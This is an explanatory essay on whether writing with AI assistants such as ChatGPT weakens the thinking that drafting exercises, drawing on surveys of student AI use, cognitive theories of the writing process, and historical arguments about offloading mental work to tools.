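# Does writing with AI weaken the thinking that writing exercises?

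## What is handed over when an AI writes

An AI writing assistant is a program that plans, drafts, rewrites or comments on text at a user's request. It is built on a large language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of writing to produce text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best known of these assistants. Many teachers treat writing as an exercise in thinking as well as a way of recording thoughts, so the spread of these programs has started an argument about whether people who write with them think less or lose some of their ability to think.

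Students who tell a survey that they "used AI to write" may have handed over very different parts of the work. Suppose a student has to write two pages on whether her town should close its main street to cars. She could ask ChatGPT which side to take and write the rest herself. She could pick her own side and ask for an outline, or paste in the assignment and ask for the finished essay. She could also write a draft alone, then ask ChatGPT to smooth the prose, or to leave the prose alone and attack the argument.

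How much she still has to do herself depends on what the AI does. If it writes an outline, she still has to write the sentences and connect the points, but she no longer chooses which points matter. If it writes the whole essay, she has at most to read it. If it rewrites her draft, the argument is still hers, but smoothing a sentence can change its meaning, and she has to notice when it does. Criticism may well add to her work. If the objection is that delivery vans need the street in the mornings, she has to find an answer or give up the point.

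The number of words the program supplies is a poor guide to what a student hands over. If she asks it which side to take, it can answer in one line, yet choosing a side after weighing both may be the part of the assignment her teacher cared about most. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2026) suggest that a student who lets the program choose a perspective on a divisive topic can lose the chance to think about the opposing ones, though they add that expectations of this kind remain speculative.

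In their own study, the researchers logged every request, keystroke and paste as 77 college students wrote an argumentative essay on a web page with ChatGPT built in. They sorted the requests using a standard model of the writing process, which divides it into planning, translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing. They added a fourth label, "all," for requests that hand over all three, such as an instruction to write an essay on the set question. Some students asked for opinions on the topic and others delegated the whole task. Because the researchers had asked everyone to write with ChatGPT, the results show how varied the requests are, but not how many students would hand over an essay if left to themselves.

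Measuring how often people use AI doesn't show how differently they use it. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, describes two students who submit the same research paper. One used AI to verify citations, test whether a drafted paragraph held together and challenge claims she was unsure of. The other started by prompting the AI and built the paper's intellectual framework from its answer. Existing questionnaires would distinguish these students, if at all, by how often they used AI. Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at one American university and sorted them into four types of reliance. "Strategic" users, who use AI deliberately and evaluate its output, made up 34.3%, and "Dependent" users, who let it displace their own control of the work, made up only 4.5%. The second figure is probably too low, because the students were describing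 themselves and few people like to call themselves dependent.

Psychologists call all of these acts cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work that a task demands. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert gave the term its usual definition in a 2016 review, with examples such as tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated image or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The term is neutral, and it also covers a student who jots down her points so she doesn't have to remember them all. But her notes only store the points, while an AI writing assistant can also find them, order them and argue for them. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) trace the worry to this difference in *Coach not crutch*, writing that search engines and GPS took over the storage or retrieval of facts, whereas AI can replace the process of thinking itself.

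### Three outcomes, and two kinds of loss

Suppose the student asks for the finished essay, reads it through and hands it in. Her teacher could now measure three things.

The most obvious thing a teacher could measure is the quality of the essay. This is assisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task while the tool is available. The teacher could also test what the student knows about the subject, for instance by asking her a week later why the shopkeepers opposed the plan. And the teacher could have her write an argument on a new question without a computer. That would measure unaided performance, which is how well the same person does without the tool. Because the question is new, it would also require transfer, the use of a skill learned on one task in a different one.

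Any of these outcomes can occur without the others. Her essay may be excellent even if she knows nothing about traffic. She may learn a lot about traffic from a well-made essay without becoming a better writer. Or she may learn something about building an argument by watching a program build one, but forget everything about traffic. A finding that AI improves people's essays therefore doesn't show what they can do afterwards, and people who can't remember their AI-written essays haven't necessarily become worse writers.

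Researchers can also conflate different outcomes. The Strategic users in Hossain's survey, who rely on AI most thoughtfully, scored lowest on every outcome measure. Hossain attributes this to the measures, in which students mostly rate statements like "I use generative AI tools to achieve X." Someone who keeps AI out of most of her work will score low on such items however well she writes. The wording of the items and Hossain's interviews support that explanation, but the students' self-reports cannot confirm that the Strategic users write better.

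It also matters whether the person had the skill to begin with. Deskilling is the decline of a skill a person already had. A lawyer who drafted letters for decades and now only prompts for them may be losing that skill. The danger for a fourteen-year-old who has never written an essay unaided is that she never learns how. These problems call for different evidence. To show deskilling, a researcher has to measure the same people before and after they started using the tool. To show that a skill never formed, the researcher has to compare young people who learned with the tool to similar ones who learned without it, probably over years.

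### Reading the experiments

Three statistical terms come up constantly in this field.

Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the tool. Jelson and colleagues found that students' confidence in their own writing predicted how often they used ChatGPT, so comparing heavy users with light ones means comparing people who differed from the start. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so researchers can attribute to the tool any gap too large for chance to explain.

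Effect size (d) is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. If essay scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the AI group averages 5 points more than the other group, d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the AI group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

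An odds ratio compares the odds of a yes-or-no result in two groups. In an invented example, 60 of 100 people who wrote with AI cannot quote a sentence from their essay, against 20 of 100 who wrote alone. The odds of failing are 60 to 40 (1.5) with AI and 20 to 80 (0.25) without it, so the odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.25, or 6. But the AI group is only three times as likely to fail. Readers who take an odds ratio to mean "times as likely" will overstate the difference, especially when the result is common.

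### How many people write with AI

Lira and colleagues cite an analysis of over a million ChatGPT conversations in which writing made up 24% of all messages and 40% of work-related ones. About two thirds of the writing requests asked the program to modify existing text rather than produce something new. "Modifying" there includes editing, translating a text, and generating a summary or an argument from it, so the figure is a little less reassuring than it sounds to anyone who mainly worries about students ordering finished essays.

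Writing fell from 34.1% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, according to data OpenAI released on October 26, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring, has been the largest category since March 2025. The figures come from a million messages a month from adults, which a language model sorts by topic so that no person reads them. OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample, so the new series does not exactly match the older one (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

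The data leave out company accounts. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), writing is more common in work messages than in others, so including company accounts would probably raise its share. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual materials was still the leading work use in early 2026, though its share was shrinking.

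Writing requests can increase even as their share of messages falls. Messages on consumer accounts grew more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, and more than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Even if message volume had stopped growing in mid-2025, a 21.4% share would be about three times as many writing requests as in July 2024.

AI use is close to universal among students. Hossain cites a 2025 survey of 1,041 British undergraduates in which 92% used AI in some form, up from 66% a year earlier, and 88% had used it for assessed work. In the 2026 survey, nearly all undergraduates used it for assessed work, and the share who put AI-generated text directly into that work has been rising slowly, according to The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026). In the United States, 57% of undergraduates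 use AI weekly, according to surveys cited in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026).

It is harder to say how many of these students hand over whole essays. College Board (2026), the American organization best known for the SAT, surveyed more than 3,000 college teachers, and 74% reported that students use AI to write essays. In September 2026, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon of Dartmouth College surveyed 1,003 students across the United States. Only 8% said that they copy and paste AI text with little editing, but 50% thought that their peers do (Dartmouth, 2026). Some students are surely understating their own use. But the 8% and 50% figures need not conflict, since a few students who paste heavily in every class would be enough for half the students to have noticed one.

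### What people fear from it

Many young Americans who write with AI also worry about its effects. In October 2025, Lira and colleagues surveyed 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28 with the polling firm Gallup. In the past month, 45% had used AI for writing, compared with 35% for making images and 23% for help with math. Yet 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier, 63% that it makes them less smart and 62% that it makes them learn less. Since 45% and 79% add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample had both written with AI and agreed that it makes people lazier. Lira and colleagues then tested these concerns in experiments with cover letters.

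College students are more worried about writing in particular. In the Dartmouth survey, 84% of the national sample said that using AI for writing can hurt the development of students' writing skills. Among Dartmouth undergraduates the figure was 92%, their highest agreement on any question. (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's abstract attributes the 92% simply to "students", but their main text ties it to Dartmouth.) In the national sample, 52% also said that working back and forth with AI produces better work than they or the AI would produce alone. At least 36% must therefore hold both opinions, which are compatible because students can expect to do better work with AI now and still write worse without it later.

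Teachers are even more pessimistic. In the *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026) of 1,057 American faculty members, 95% said generative AI would increase students' overreliance on such tools, and 90% said it would reduce students' critical thinking.

None of these answers measures an ability. The Gallup questions were about "people," and someone can easily think that a tool makes people lazy without having noticed it in themselves. The questions also differ in the kind of loss they cover. Dartmouth's was about developing skills, so it concerns students who may never acquire them, while "diminish" in the Elon survey could mean either that or a decline in thinking skills students already have.

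Three positions underlie the survey answers. Some people see writing as a way of working out what one thinks, and they hold that a person who lets an AI draft skips that work and, over time, becomes less able to do it. Others reply that people have always handed mental work to tools and have benefited from it. Still others say the effect depends on which part of the writing a person hands over, so a student who asks for objections to her argument should expect a different effect from one who asks the same program for a finished essay.

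## The case that writing is a way of thinking

People who worry that writers think less when AI drafts for them start from the claim that much of the thinking in an essay happens during drafting. Most writers begin with something vaguer than a finished argument. As they turn it into sentences, they find out what is missing, what doesn't follow and sometimes what they believe.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport put the claim very strongly: "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking." Paul Graham, a programmer and investor known for his essays, quoted that line in *Writes and Write-Nots* (2024) and warned that once AI lets most people stop writing, the world will divide into people who think and people who don't. "Writing is thinking," a 2025 editorial in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*, urged scientists to keep writing their own papers because they discover new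 ideas as they write. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, points out to fellow academics that people often repeat the phrase "writing is thinking" without knowing where the idea came from.

This testimony comes from people who write often and well, so it may not hold for everyone else. The theories behind it are more detailed and differ on where in the writing process the thinking happens.

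### What a writer has to spell out

Emig (1977), in *Writing as a Mode of Learning*, made the case to American writing teachers by comparing writing with talk. A speaker can point at things and notice when a listener looks puzzled, but a writer's reader is usually absent, so the writer has to put the context on the page. Emig took from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea that people talk to themselves in a highly compressed form, mostly leaving out the subject of the sentence because they already know it. In writing they have to supply the subject and show how one point bears on the next, which Vygotsky called "deliberate structuring of the web of meaning."

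Writing is also slow, and it leaves a visible record that a person can reread and change, which is hard to do with a passing thought. Emig cites Jean-Paul Sartre, who gave up writing when he lost his sight and did not want to use a tape recorder instead. With a tape, Sartre said, the machine sets the speed, and the listener is always behind or ahead of it.

Parts of Emig's case are weak. Her claim that writing involves "the fullest possible functioning of the brain" relies on findings about the right hemisphere that she called very tentative. She also called writing a unique way of learning without comparing it to composing a film or a set of equations, though she admitted that a full case would need such comparisons. She measured nothing, and she closed by warning that writing might not remain central to education unless researchers could show what learners lose without it.

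Emig distinguished originating a piece of language, as a writer does, from re-creating somebody else's, as a reader does. She regarded reading as active work, but by her distinction a student who asks ChatGPT for an essay and studies it carefully is still doing what a reader does.

### Free buses

Linda Flower and John Hayes published their theory of the writing process in 1981. They and their colleagues worked mostly from recordings of people who spoke their thoughts aloud as they wrote. The theory divides writing into planning, translating (putting ideas into words) and reviewing, which Jelson and colleagues later used to sort students' ChatGPT requests. Flower and Hayes argued that any of these processes can interrupt any other, rather than occurring in fixed stages. A writer may plan halfway through a sentence or reject a sentence before writing it down.

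An invented example shows why the interruptions matter. A student is writing an opinion piece in favor of free buses. She reasons that without fares, more people will ride, so there will be fewer cars and less traffic. The argument seems complete in her head.

She drafts the part about fares without trouble. Then she writes, "Every new rider is a driver who has left the car at home," and stops. In her plan the new riders were only "more people." To write the sentence she had to say who they were, and when she reads it back she doubts it. A driver already pays for fuel, insurance and parking, so a two-dollar fare is probably not what keeps him off the bus. Two dollars matters more to someone with little money, who may not own a car, so the new riders may be people who used to walk.

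She found the fault by reviewing, when she read her own sentence and judged it false. But translating her plan into sentences had exposed it, because the plan didn't specify who the riders were. She found it half a page in, long before she had a draft to revise.

So she goes back to planning. She imagines that free buses attract 1,000 new riders a day, of whom 700 used to walk, 100 used to cycle and 200 used to drive. That would remove at most 200 car trips a day, a fifth of what her sentence implied. She made those numbers up, so she looks for a survey of how new riders used to travel, and finds that most of them walked.

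Now she could drop the policy or find a better reason for it. She decides that free buses are worth having because they take people without cars to jobs and clinics too far to walk to, and that a city should charge more for parking if it wants less traffic. Her title and opening paragraph are about traffic jams, so she has to cut both. Her paragraph on fares can stay, but it now supports a point about poverty. The new argument also raises an objection she didn't have to answer an hour ago. If the aim is to help people without much money, why not give them free passes and let everyone else pay?

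If she had given her three-step plan to ChatGPT, it might have written a smooth paragraph that left the fault in, or it might have warned her about the walkers. With the warning, she could have ended up with a sound essay, but she wouldn't have found the problem herself, which matters to someone who thinks of writing as exercise.

In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later dropped planning and reviewing as separate basic processes, along with the "monitor" that controlled when the writer switched between them. As Galbraith and Baaijen (2018) describe the newer version in *The Work of Writing*, the writer proposes ideas, turns them into language and transcribes them, and an evaluating process checks the output at every step. The student's discovery fits this version just as well, since she evaluated a sentence and had to propose something else.

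### Telling what one knows

Many people would have written the sentence about drivers and carried on. In the 1980s, Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, two psychologists in Toronto, explained the difference with two models of how people write, knowledge-telling and knowledge-transforming.

In knowledge-telling, the writer takes a cue from the assignment ("buses") or from the type of text ("give a reason"), searches memory for a match, checks that it seems appropriate and writes it down. That sentence then cues the next one. McCutchen (2011), in *From novice to expert*, describes a seven-year-old who thought aloud while writing about swimming. She wrote almost word for word what she said. Once she noticed that all her sentences started with "My," she wrote "My" on three lines in a row and began filling them in. Adults can do this too, and on a familiar topic the result can be sensible and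 well organized because their memories are already organized that way.

In knowledge-transforming, the writer works at once on problems of content, such as what is true and what follows from what, and on the rhetorical problem of getting the reader to accept the point. A problem of one kind can turn into a problem of the other. The student with the buses had the rhetorical problem of getting her reader from "more riders" to "less traffic," and it became a factual question about who the riders were. The answer changed her belief, which changed what she wanted to persuade people of. Bereiter and Scardamalia thought this back-and-forth explains why skilled writers so often say their own conclusions surprised them.

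Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia (1988), in *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition*, looked for the two processes in 42 people, from fourth graders to adults, as they planned aloud a one-page essay on whether children should choose their own school subjects. The researchers rated each person's main point. "No, I don't think students should choose" got the lowest rating because it merely answers the question, while "The degree of choice should increase with age" got the highest. People with the lowest-rated points typically took about 15 seconds to state them, and the rest took about six and a half minutes.

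The researchers also counted six kinds of planning that they associated with transforming, such as searching for a main point or checking whether all the ideas fit together. Of the 24 people with the lowest-rated points, only four did any of this planning. The four people with the highest-rated points did nearly five of the six kinds on average. Adults differ from fourth graders in many other ways, but the link between this planning and better points held even among people in the same grade.

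All of this thinking in the study happened before anyone began the essay, which is awkward for the view that the thinking happens in drafting. In 34 of the 42 cases, the main point in the essay got the same rating as the one in the plan. Five essays had a better point than their plan, and three had a worse one. The researchers had told everyone to plan as much as possible first, and a one-page essay leaves little room for discoveries, so longer pieces might turn out differently. But people can evidently do a lot of transforming before they draft.

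Students can also draft without thinking through their main point. In a second experiment, students wrote about an underappreciated occupation and then judged statements of their essay's main point. Some received a statement built around a minor detail. Seven of the eight fifth graders in that group said it put their main point more clearly than their own essay did, compared with one of the eight eleventh graders. The groups were too small for the exact numbers to mean much, but it seems that a ten-year-old can fill a page without having decided what it is about. If she had an AI write that page, she might skip very little thinking, but she would also miss some of the practice that leads to the harder kind of writing.

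### Ideas that form in the sentence

Bereiter and Scardamalia's model is about deliberate problem-solving. David Galbraith, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, thinks this leaves out the most interesting part of writing. In his view, much of what writers know is implicit and becomes a definite idea only when they put it into a sentence, so they have no store of finished ideas to choose from.

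He borrows the mechanism from connectionist models, computer models that hold knowledge in the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Galbraith and Baaijen describe a small network of this kind that outputs "grow, move, fly, sing" when given "canary" and "can." The network produces this output each time from the same connections it uses for all its other outputs, and doesn't store the sentence "canaries can sing" anywhere.

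On this account, writing works in cycles. The topic activates the writer's network of connections, which settles on the best available response. She puts that response into words, but one sentence can capture only part of it. The sentence then feeds back into the network and dampens the part she has already expressed, so what she left out is more likely to come next. Sometimes what comes next contradicts what she has just written.

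Galbraith and Baaijen illustrate this with an invented student explaining why a balance beam tips. She writes that the heavier side goes down, then that this is true only if the weights are in the same place, then that a weight nearer the center might not tip the beam, and finally that tipping may depend on both weight and distance. Each statement prompts the next. They also describe a real participant writing about whether dependence on the internet is a good thing. She listed good and bad effects but had no conclusion when she set out to write one. Over several paragraphs she considered banning the internet, decided against it, remembered an alcohol industry slogan about drinking in moderation and arrived at "enjoy the internet but in moderation." She made that phrase her title and deleted the paragraphs that led her to it.

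The student with the buses could have found the walkers in the same way. Writing "every new rider is a driver" may have made her notice that it was false, without her ever having asked who the new riders were. In a 2004 study by Perry Klein, university students thought aloud while writing explanations of simple scientific demonstrations. Among those whose explanations improved, a substantial minority wrote down an explanation and immediately rejected it, with no reasoning in between.

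The two theories have different implications for outlining. If discovery comes from deliberate problem-solving, a writer can do much of it in an outline, but if it comes from sentences that prompt other sentences, a detailed outline may get in the way. Baaijen and Galbraith (2018) tested this in *Discovery Through Writing* with 84 Dutch university students, who each wrote an article in half an hour. The researchers randomly assigned students either to make an outline first or to only sum up their opinion in one sentence, and recorded every keystroke. Before and after writing, the students rated how much they knew about the topic.

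Students who had outlined generally reported only small gains in understanding. Students who had started with one sentence and then written in quick bursts, correcting as they went, reported the largest gains. Those who rearranged the whole text as they wrote also reported larger gains. But the students whose understanding grew most did not, overall, write better articles.

That fits Galbraith's theory better than its rival. But the students were rating their own knowledge, and someone who has just spent half an hour on a topic may feel she understands it better without having learned much. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to write quickly or slowly, so the link between quick bursts and larger gains is only a correlation. If the result holds up, a teacher can't tell from an essay's grade how much thinking the student did.

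### Why the page helps

Separate research explains why people have trouble doing all this in their heads. Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind and work on at once. Kellogg (2008), in *Training writing skills*, calls thinking and writing "practically twins" in mature adults and describes how much a good writer has to keep in mind. She has to plan, write sentences and review them, while keeping track of what she means, what the text says and what a reader would make of it, which may all differ. The written text acts as an external memory. Once the claim about drivers is on the page, the student can stop trying to remember it and start asking whether it is true.

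Experiments show that limited working memory constrains writing. In one that McCutchen reports, children wrote stories that had to end with a given sentence, and they did markedly worse when the sentence imposed more conditions than their working memory could hold. Adults who have to write in joined-up capital letters, which almost nobody practices, produce shorter sentences and worse texts. Kellogg thinks the same limits explain why college students tend to revise their words but not their argument. They apparently know how to do more, because eight minutes of instruction on revising the whole text improves their second drafts.

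A defender of AI could also use this research to argue that if spelling and typing take up attention, handing them to a machine should leave more for the ideas. The evidence on dictation, which also relieves the writer of spelling and handwriting, is less encouraging. McCutchen describes a study by Bereiter and Scardamalia in which children produced longer texts when they dictated, but raters saw little difference in quality. When the researchers prompted the children to keep going, the handwritten texts became better than the dictated ones. The children still composed every sentence themselves, though, so the study doesn't show what happens when a program does.

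### The argument against outsourcing

Put together, these theories support an argument with four premises.

1. Drafting leads a writer to structure and combine ideas in ways that she would not have managed otherwise.
2. People acquire and keep this ability only by exercising it.
3. A person who lets an AI draft for her doesn't get the exercise.
4. Nothing else that she does gives her the same exercise.

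It follows that someone who regularly lets an AI draft will end up worse at structuring and combining ideas than if she had drafted for herself. This conclusion depends on all four premises. The more modest conclusion that she will think less about free buses this afternoon requires only that drafting would have made her think about them and that she didn't do it.

Part of the first premise is theory. Nobody can watch a writer's implicit knowledge turn into a sentence, so researchers can check Galbraith's mechanism only through its predictions. Experiments can test whether people understand a subject better after writing about it, and many have. Yet four decades after Emig asked for such evidence, Baaijen and Galbraith complained that researchers had mostly assumed, rather than directly tested, the link between the processes of writing and the writer's understanding.

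Testing the second premise would take a long time. Kellogg compares writing to chess and the violin. The best violinists have practiced alone for more than 10,000 hours and amateurs for about 1,500, and he estimates that becoming a mature writer takes more than two decades of growth, teaching and training. These comparisons are about how people acquire a skill, so they are only weak evidence about losing one.

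Researchers can test the third premise directly by watching people write with AI, and the answer will depend on what the writers ask it to do. In *Procedural Collapse*, Kim and Mei (2026) separate "instrumental" work such as fixing typos, which they think a writer can safely leave to AI, from the "constitutive" work through which she comes to understand her subject. They also argue that good intentions won't keep a student engaged if she asks for a whole essay. Someone drafting alone deals with the structure, the claims and the sentences one after another. A finished draft presents them all at once, and if she can't keep them all in mind, she only checks whether the text looks complete. Their short paper contains no experiment, but others could test its prediction that engagement will fall as the load on working memory rises, however motivated the writer is.

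The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Each possible substitute for writing is easy enough to test, but there are many, including debating, teaching, programming and arguing with friends, and none of the theories rules them out. Emig came closest when she called writing unique, but she left out the comparisons needed to show it.

### People who think without writing

Taken literally, Lamport's line is false, because many people think well without writing. Socrates left no writings. Some scientists work out their ideas on walks or at a blackboard with a colleague, and Emig herself said that some people need to talk before they write.

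Some experimental evidence also supports the objection. Psychologists call people who adapt what they say to their audience "high self-monitors." In several earlier studies by Galbraith, which Baaijen and Galbraith review, these people had more new ideas when they made notes for an essay than when they wrote it out in full. People who mainly express what they already feel had more new ideas when they wrote full text. Both groups reported about the same change in understanding.

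A defender of writing can accept all this and still keep most of the argument. Socrates had people to argue with, and a colleague at a blackboard can ask who the new riders will be, but a person thinking alone has no one to question her. If Vygotsky was right about inner speech, she can go on thinking "more people will ride" for weeks without having to say which people. Writing the sentence out is an easy way to discover the gap without another person's help. This reply does weaken the fourth premise, since it concedes that good conversation can achieve much of what writing does. The remaining claim is about practice, since for most students an essay is the main occasion on which anyone expects them to set out a whole argument and make it coherent.

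Writers who get their best ideas from notes still do some of their thinking by writing, because they wrote the notes themselves. They might lose little by letting an AI turn a finished plan into paragraphs, but a good deal by asking it for the plan.

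## The case that handing work to tools frees the mind

The best-known early complaint that a tool weakens the mind is about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, which may date from the early 300s BCE, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented letters. Theuth promises King Thamus that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention. He says that people who can look things up will stop practicing their memory, so letters will remind them of things rather than help them remember. He adds that they will read a lot without being taught, and will seem wise when they mostly know nothing.

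Socrates then adds his own complaint that a written speech, like a painting, looks alive but only repeats the same words when a reader questions it, and needs its author to defend it. He accepts writing as an amusement and as a store of reminders for old age, but for serious teaching he wants live conversation, in which the speaker can answer questions.

Defenders of AI like the story of Socrates's warning about writing because people went on writing and hardly anyone now regrets it. In the *New Scientist* article *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, Frankel (2025) says Socrates's fears seem misplaced, citing evidence that writing things down improves memory. Plato also published the warning in writing, so he can't have thought it a reason to stop writing.

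But Thamus may have been right about memory. He predicted that people who relied on writing would practice their memories less, and few people today could recite a long poem. The psychologist Lauren Richmond told Frankel that someone who writes a shopping list and then forgets to bring it is worse off than if she had planned to remember the items. Thamus left out what people would gain in exchange, such as laws that anyone can check and arguments that outlive the people who made them. The loss was therefore real but worth accepting, which doesn't guarantee that the next exchange will be as good.

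His complaint about false wisdom also applies more closely to ChatGPT than Socrates's complaint about silence does, because a chatbot answers questions. But a student can use it to hand in an essay on traffic that she couldn't defend.

### Cavalry charges

The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that giving up some mental tasks helps us think. In a passage people still quote, he wrote that civilization advances by adding to the "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them." He complained that eminent people get this backwards when they say in speeches that we should think about what we are doing. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and which an army should save for decisive moments.

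Whitehead's main example was notation. A Roman multiplying XXXIV by XXVII got little help from the symbols. A ten-year-old who writes 34 × 27 can put the digits in columns, follow a routine and get 918 without any insight into numbers. Whitehead thought nothing would have astonished a Greek mathematician more than learning that most people could do long division. He added that professional mathematicians do very little arithmetic, and that many of them dislike it and aren't especially good at it. Mathematics has not suffered from their losing this skill, if they ever had it.

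*A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"*, by the mathematician Hales (2024), reads the remark as predicting automation. But in Whitehead's examples people do the operations themselves, and can do them without thinking because they have practiced. Earlier in the book, Whitehead writes that nobody can appreciate the rhythm of Milton while still having to spell out the words. A fluent reader has learned to decode words so well that she no longer notices doing it, but a student who has ChatGPT write her paragraphs hasn't become fluent at writing them.

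Whitehead also warned teachers about "inert ideas," which he defined as ideas "merely received into the mind without being utilized, or tested" (reprinted in Education Week, 2007). A student who asks AI for an essay, skims it and submits it would be left with many such ideas. Still, his basic point applies to machines too. Attention is scarce, so a tool that saves some of it leaves more for other things, if the person uses it for them.

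### Otto's notebook

Whitehead treated good notation as a way to spare the mind some work. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, went further, arguing that some tools are literally part of the mind. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can turn a shape 90 degrees on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 in their heads, and they often do so to find out whether the shape will fit. If an implant in the player's brain turned the shapes, most people would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers ask why turning them on a screen shouldn't count as thinking too.

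Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, hears about it too, recalls the address and walks there. Inga clearly believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same is true of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

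This matters for how to test the effects of AI. Otto would do badly without his notebook, but so would Inga if a surgeon removed part of her brain, and nobody would call that a fair test of what she knows. On this view, a teacher who takes away ChatGPT to find out what a student can "really" do is making a similar mistake, because unaided performance would measure only part of the student's mind.

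Clark and Chalmers didn't apply this to every tool, though. They considered Otto a clear case because he nearly always consults his notebook, can easily get at its contents, accepts them automatically, and put them there after consciously endorsing them. They thought the last condition debatable. A freshly generated essay doesn't meet it, since the student has never seen the claims before. Under the condition about automatic acceptance, the less a student checks ChatGPT's output, the better ChatGPT qualifies as part of her mind. Otto's mind would extend into his notebook just as much if the notebook were full of mistakes, because the theory is about where thinking takes place. It therefore doesn't help the student work out how to use ChatGPT well.

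Andy Clark seems to agree. He told Frankel in 2025 that people should treat generative AI like "a colleague that sometimes has great ideas" and sometimes goes completely wrong. He is fairly relaxed about using it to gather publicly available information, as long as the user double-checks. But his view is a good deal more cautious than the claim that tools free the mind. He says that people who think about a subject before turning to AI write more interesting, original and better-structured essays. He also says that "offloading begets offloading," and worries about what happens to people who depend on an online service when a power cut or a cyberattack takes it down.

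Some philosophers think that generative AI doesn't fit the Otto model. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a term for this new case and includes writing among its examples. In a seminar at the University of Sussex, *Transforming agency through generative midtended cognition*, Xabier Barandiaran placed "midtended" creation between work that a person steers from within and work that extends beyond her. Otto's notebook contains only what he put into it, while a program can finish a writer's sentence in a way she never intended, and she may then decide that this is what she meant.

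### What programmers stopped doing

Programming is probably the most encouraging precedent. A computer's processor carries out only very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place in memory to another. Early programmers wrote these instructions one by one, either as numeric codes (machine language) or as short names for the codes (assembly language). According to John Backus, in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, almost all programming before 1954 was done this way, and programmers rightly saw it as a creative art.

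To add a year's interest to a bank balance in machine code, a programmer has to decide where in memory to keep the balance and the interest rate, then write instructions to fetch the balance, multiply it by the rate, add the original balance and store the result. If her machine has no built-in way of handling decimal points, she also has to keep track of where the point falls. Backus (1976) remembered this kind of work as "really fun," though he recalled that programmers also had to fit everything into a tiny memory and use every trick they could think of to make a program fast enough to justify its cost.

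Backus led the IBM team that created FORTRAN, a programming language, and its compiler, a program that translates FORTRAN into the processor's own instructions. The programmer could now write something close to BALANCE = BALANCE + BALANCE * RATE, and the compiler would produce the instructions. After a one-day course, one early user wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours, and the compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. FORTRAN's creators picked this example and admitted that such examples are seldom a good measure of a system. The program's output was wrong, so the user studied it to find out why.

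Backus wrote that programming and debugging had made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer. A year and a half after FORTRAN came into use, Backus (1958) estimated the saving on that work at about four to one, and thought the compiler was producing over half of the instructions written for some sixty installations of IBM's 704 computer.

Once they had compilers, programmers mostly stopped choosing machine instructions and assigning memory. They still had to decide what to calculate and in what order, and to notice when an answer looked wrong. They used the time they saved to write larger programs, and scientists who had never learned a machine's instructions began writing programs themselves. Most programmers today have never written much assembly language, and few people think they reason worse for it.

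### Cheap sentences

The same could happen to writers. If producing sentences takes almost no effort, a writer can focus on deciding what the piece is for, whether its evidence is good, and which claims she would defend to someone who disagrees.

The student who wanted free buses wrote half a page before she discovered that new riders might be people who used to walk. ChatGPT could have given her a complete draft in seconds. If that draft had contained her sentence about every new rider being a driver, she might well have caught the error there too, because she had originally caught it by reading the sentence and judging it false. She could then have spent an hour on surveys of how riders used to travel. She could also have asked for one essay in favor of free buses and another in favor of free passes for people with little money, and compared them. Few students would draft both by hand.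 Slow drafting also gives a writer a reason to keep her first position, since changing her mind means throwing away her work. This student had to cut her title and opening paragraph, and a more tired student might have kept them along with the bad argument.

This is a serious reply to the view that the thinking happens in drafting. On this argument, writers do discover problems by looking at sentences, but the sentences don't have to be their own. The weak point is that the student may not spend the hour she saves on surveys, and may instead hand in the first draft and go out.

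### People who had others write for them

Long before computers, some people could get someone else to write for them. In ancient Athens, people who went to court had to speak for themselves, and many paid a professional to write the speech. Lysias, whose speech about love starts the conversation in the *Phaedrus*, was one of the best known of these writers. His clients still had to tell him what had happened, learn the speech and deliver it to a jury.

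For most of history, people who couldn't write went to a scribe when they needed a letter. A woman who wanted to ask her brother for money had to know how much she needed and why he ought to send it, and the scribe could supply the greetings and customary phrases. Dictating to a secretary hands over even less, because the speaker still composes every sentence. John Milton dictated *Paradise Lost* to helpers after he went blind, and Henry James dictated his late novels to a typist.

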